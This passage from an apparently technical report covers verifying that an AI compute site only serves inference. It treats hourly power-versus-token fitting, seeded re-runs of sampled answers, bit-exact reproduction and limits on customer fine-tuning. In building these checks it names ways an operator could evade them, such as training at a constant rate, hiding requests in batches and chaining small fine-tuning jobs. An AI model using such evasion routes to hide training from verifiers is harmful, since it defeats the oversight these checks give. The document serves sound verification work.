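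This last leftover equals 2,840 GPU-hours a day. That wouldn't advance a very large training run much, but it is more than the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* used in total.

### Following demand through the day

The verifier can compare tokens and power hour by hour, since a daily total hides what happened at night. On a site that only serves, power should fall when customers go to sleep. If the number of tokens halves and the power hardly changes, something else is using the machines.

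An operator could avoid that pattern by training at a constant rate around the clock. To look for this, the verifier can fit a line

P = P₀ + b × n

where P is the site's power in a given hour, n is the number of tokens delivered, and b is the extra power for each additional token per hour. P₀ is the power that would remain if demand fell to nothing. It should be close to the idle level that inspectors have measured, and constant training would raise it.

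At real sites, energy use won't rise in a straight line with the number of tokens served. A server handles fewer requests together at quiet times, so each token takes more energy, and a site that is only serving can appear to have a small hidden load at night. Night-time work may also be genuine. DeepSeek offers off-peak discounts, which encourage customers to send large batch jobs then, and these jobs can even have a rhythm like that of training. The token log should include them, so the verifier can re-run a sample.

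### Re-running a sample of answers

To check that logged answers are real, the verifier can send the same prompts to the same model on trusted hardware. This takes much less computing than producing the answers did, because the verifier can feed in each finished answer all at once, as in prefill. If a prompt and its answer together average 2,500 tokens, one server at LMSYS's prefill speed could check 3,200 answers in about two and a half minutes.

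Re-running a request often gives a different output even when the operator is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

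Services normally choose tokens partly at random, which adds another source of disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues remove it by having the operator and the verifier share the random seed. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and the software adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature. It then picks the token with the highest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly. Where they don't, the verifier calculates how far the operator's token fell short of its own choice:

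δ = z(verifier's token) − z(operator's token)

Rounding differences change the output only when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, so δ is usually small if the operator is honest. A large δ, or too many small ones, suggests that the operator ran something else.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method used 300 output tokens to detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4-bit numbers. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the method missed the smallest changes when the honest examples came from several types of GPU, but detected them when the verifier used the same set-up as the operator.

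None of these tests involved a model that had trained a little further. One reinforcement learning update probably changes a model's answers less than 4-bit compression does, while hundreds of updates should be easier to notice. A verifier would need to measure how few updates re-runs can detect before using them to show that weights have stayed fixed.

A verifier can't treat every mismatch as an offence, because honest answers can also differ when re-run. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest answers from four models with the seed fixed. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. Their test therefore combines evidence from many answers, keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts. That limit holds only while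 the prompts, model and serving software remain like those used to set up the test.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers needn't accept any mismatch between the original run and a re-run. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards, when the GPU type, software, number format and division of the model among chips were the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Besides the hardware and software setup, the operator only has to record how many requests it processed together at each step. The re-run then passes only if it matches exactly.

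The verifier may not need the same GPUs. *Hawkeye* (2026) also considers an auditor repeating GPU work on an ordinary processor, where the rounding would normally differ. Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights, mostly one block at a time. Nobody has shown that this is practical for frontier models.

Exact re-runs could also expose hidden work. If an operator slipped undeclared requests in among the declared ones, the number of requests processed together (the batch size) would change, which would alter the rounding in the declared answers. However, in Cankaya's experiments, batch size made no difference during prefill once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results during decode. Some developers now use software that makes answers independent of batch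 size, which makes honest re-runs simpler but removes this evidence.

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared model produced the declared answer. Rollouts from the start of a training run would also pass, because the weights haven't changed yet. Re-running therefore has to be combined with evidence that the answers were delivered to genuine customers. Both checks involve private conversations, so they would have to take place in a facility that neither side could use to copy data.

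### When small fine-tuning jobs are allowed

Many services let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. If the agreement permits this, weight updates, bursts of gradients and new checkpoints are not enough to refute the operator's claim that the cluster is only serving. The verifier has to judge how much training took place and whether the separate fine-tuning jobs are parts of one larger training run.

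Allowing fine-tuning would weaken the signature check most. The verifier would have to include fine-tuning in the reference recordings, and training in the reference can make the detector miss other training, as it did in Kimpson's tests. A site meter can't distinguish a forbidden job from permitted ones of the same size.

It would be simpler to keep all fine-tuning on a few designated servers. The verifier could then treat any training elsewhere as a violation and inspect the designated servers closely. They should have slow connections to the rest of the site, so that they couldn't join a larger run.

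The agreement also needs a limit on the amount of training. Using six operations per weight per token, a customer who fine-tunes a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens needs

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

which 128 accelerators at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 14 minutes. An operator could still cut a forbidden run into pieces of this size. A run of 10²³ operations would take about 2,400 of them, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. Genuine customers mostly start from the standard model. The operator should therefore record a hash of the weights at the start and end of every job, which would let the verifier find long chains. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, so the limit should apply to the operator's sites together and not to each one separately.

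The verifier can check individual jobs by re-running parts of them. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* mentions two existing designs. VeriML checks a sample of training iterations so that customers pay only for work the provider did, and AFTUNE checks sampled pieces of fine-tuning and inference inside a protected area of the processor.

For reinforcement learning, the limit should count rollouts as training, and the token log should list them under the job that used them. A limit that counts only the machine time for updates leaves out the time spent generating those rollouts. In the larger model's main stage in *CantoneseLLM v2*, everything except generation took 13.4% of the time, so the whole stage took more than seven times as long as its updates.
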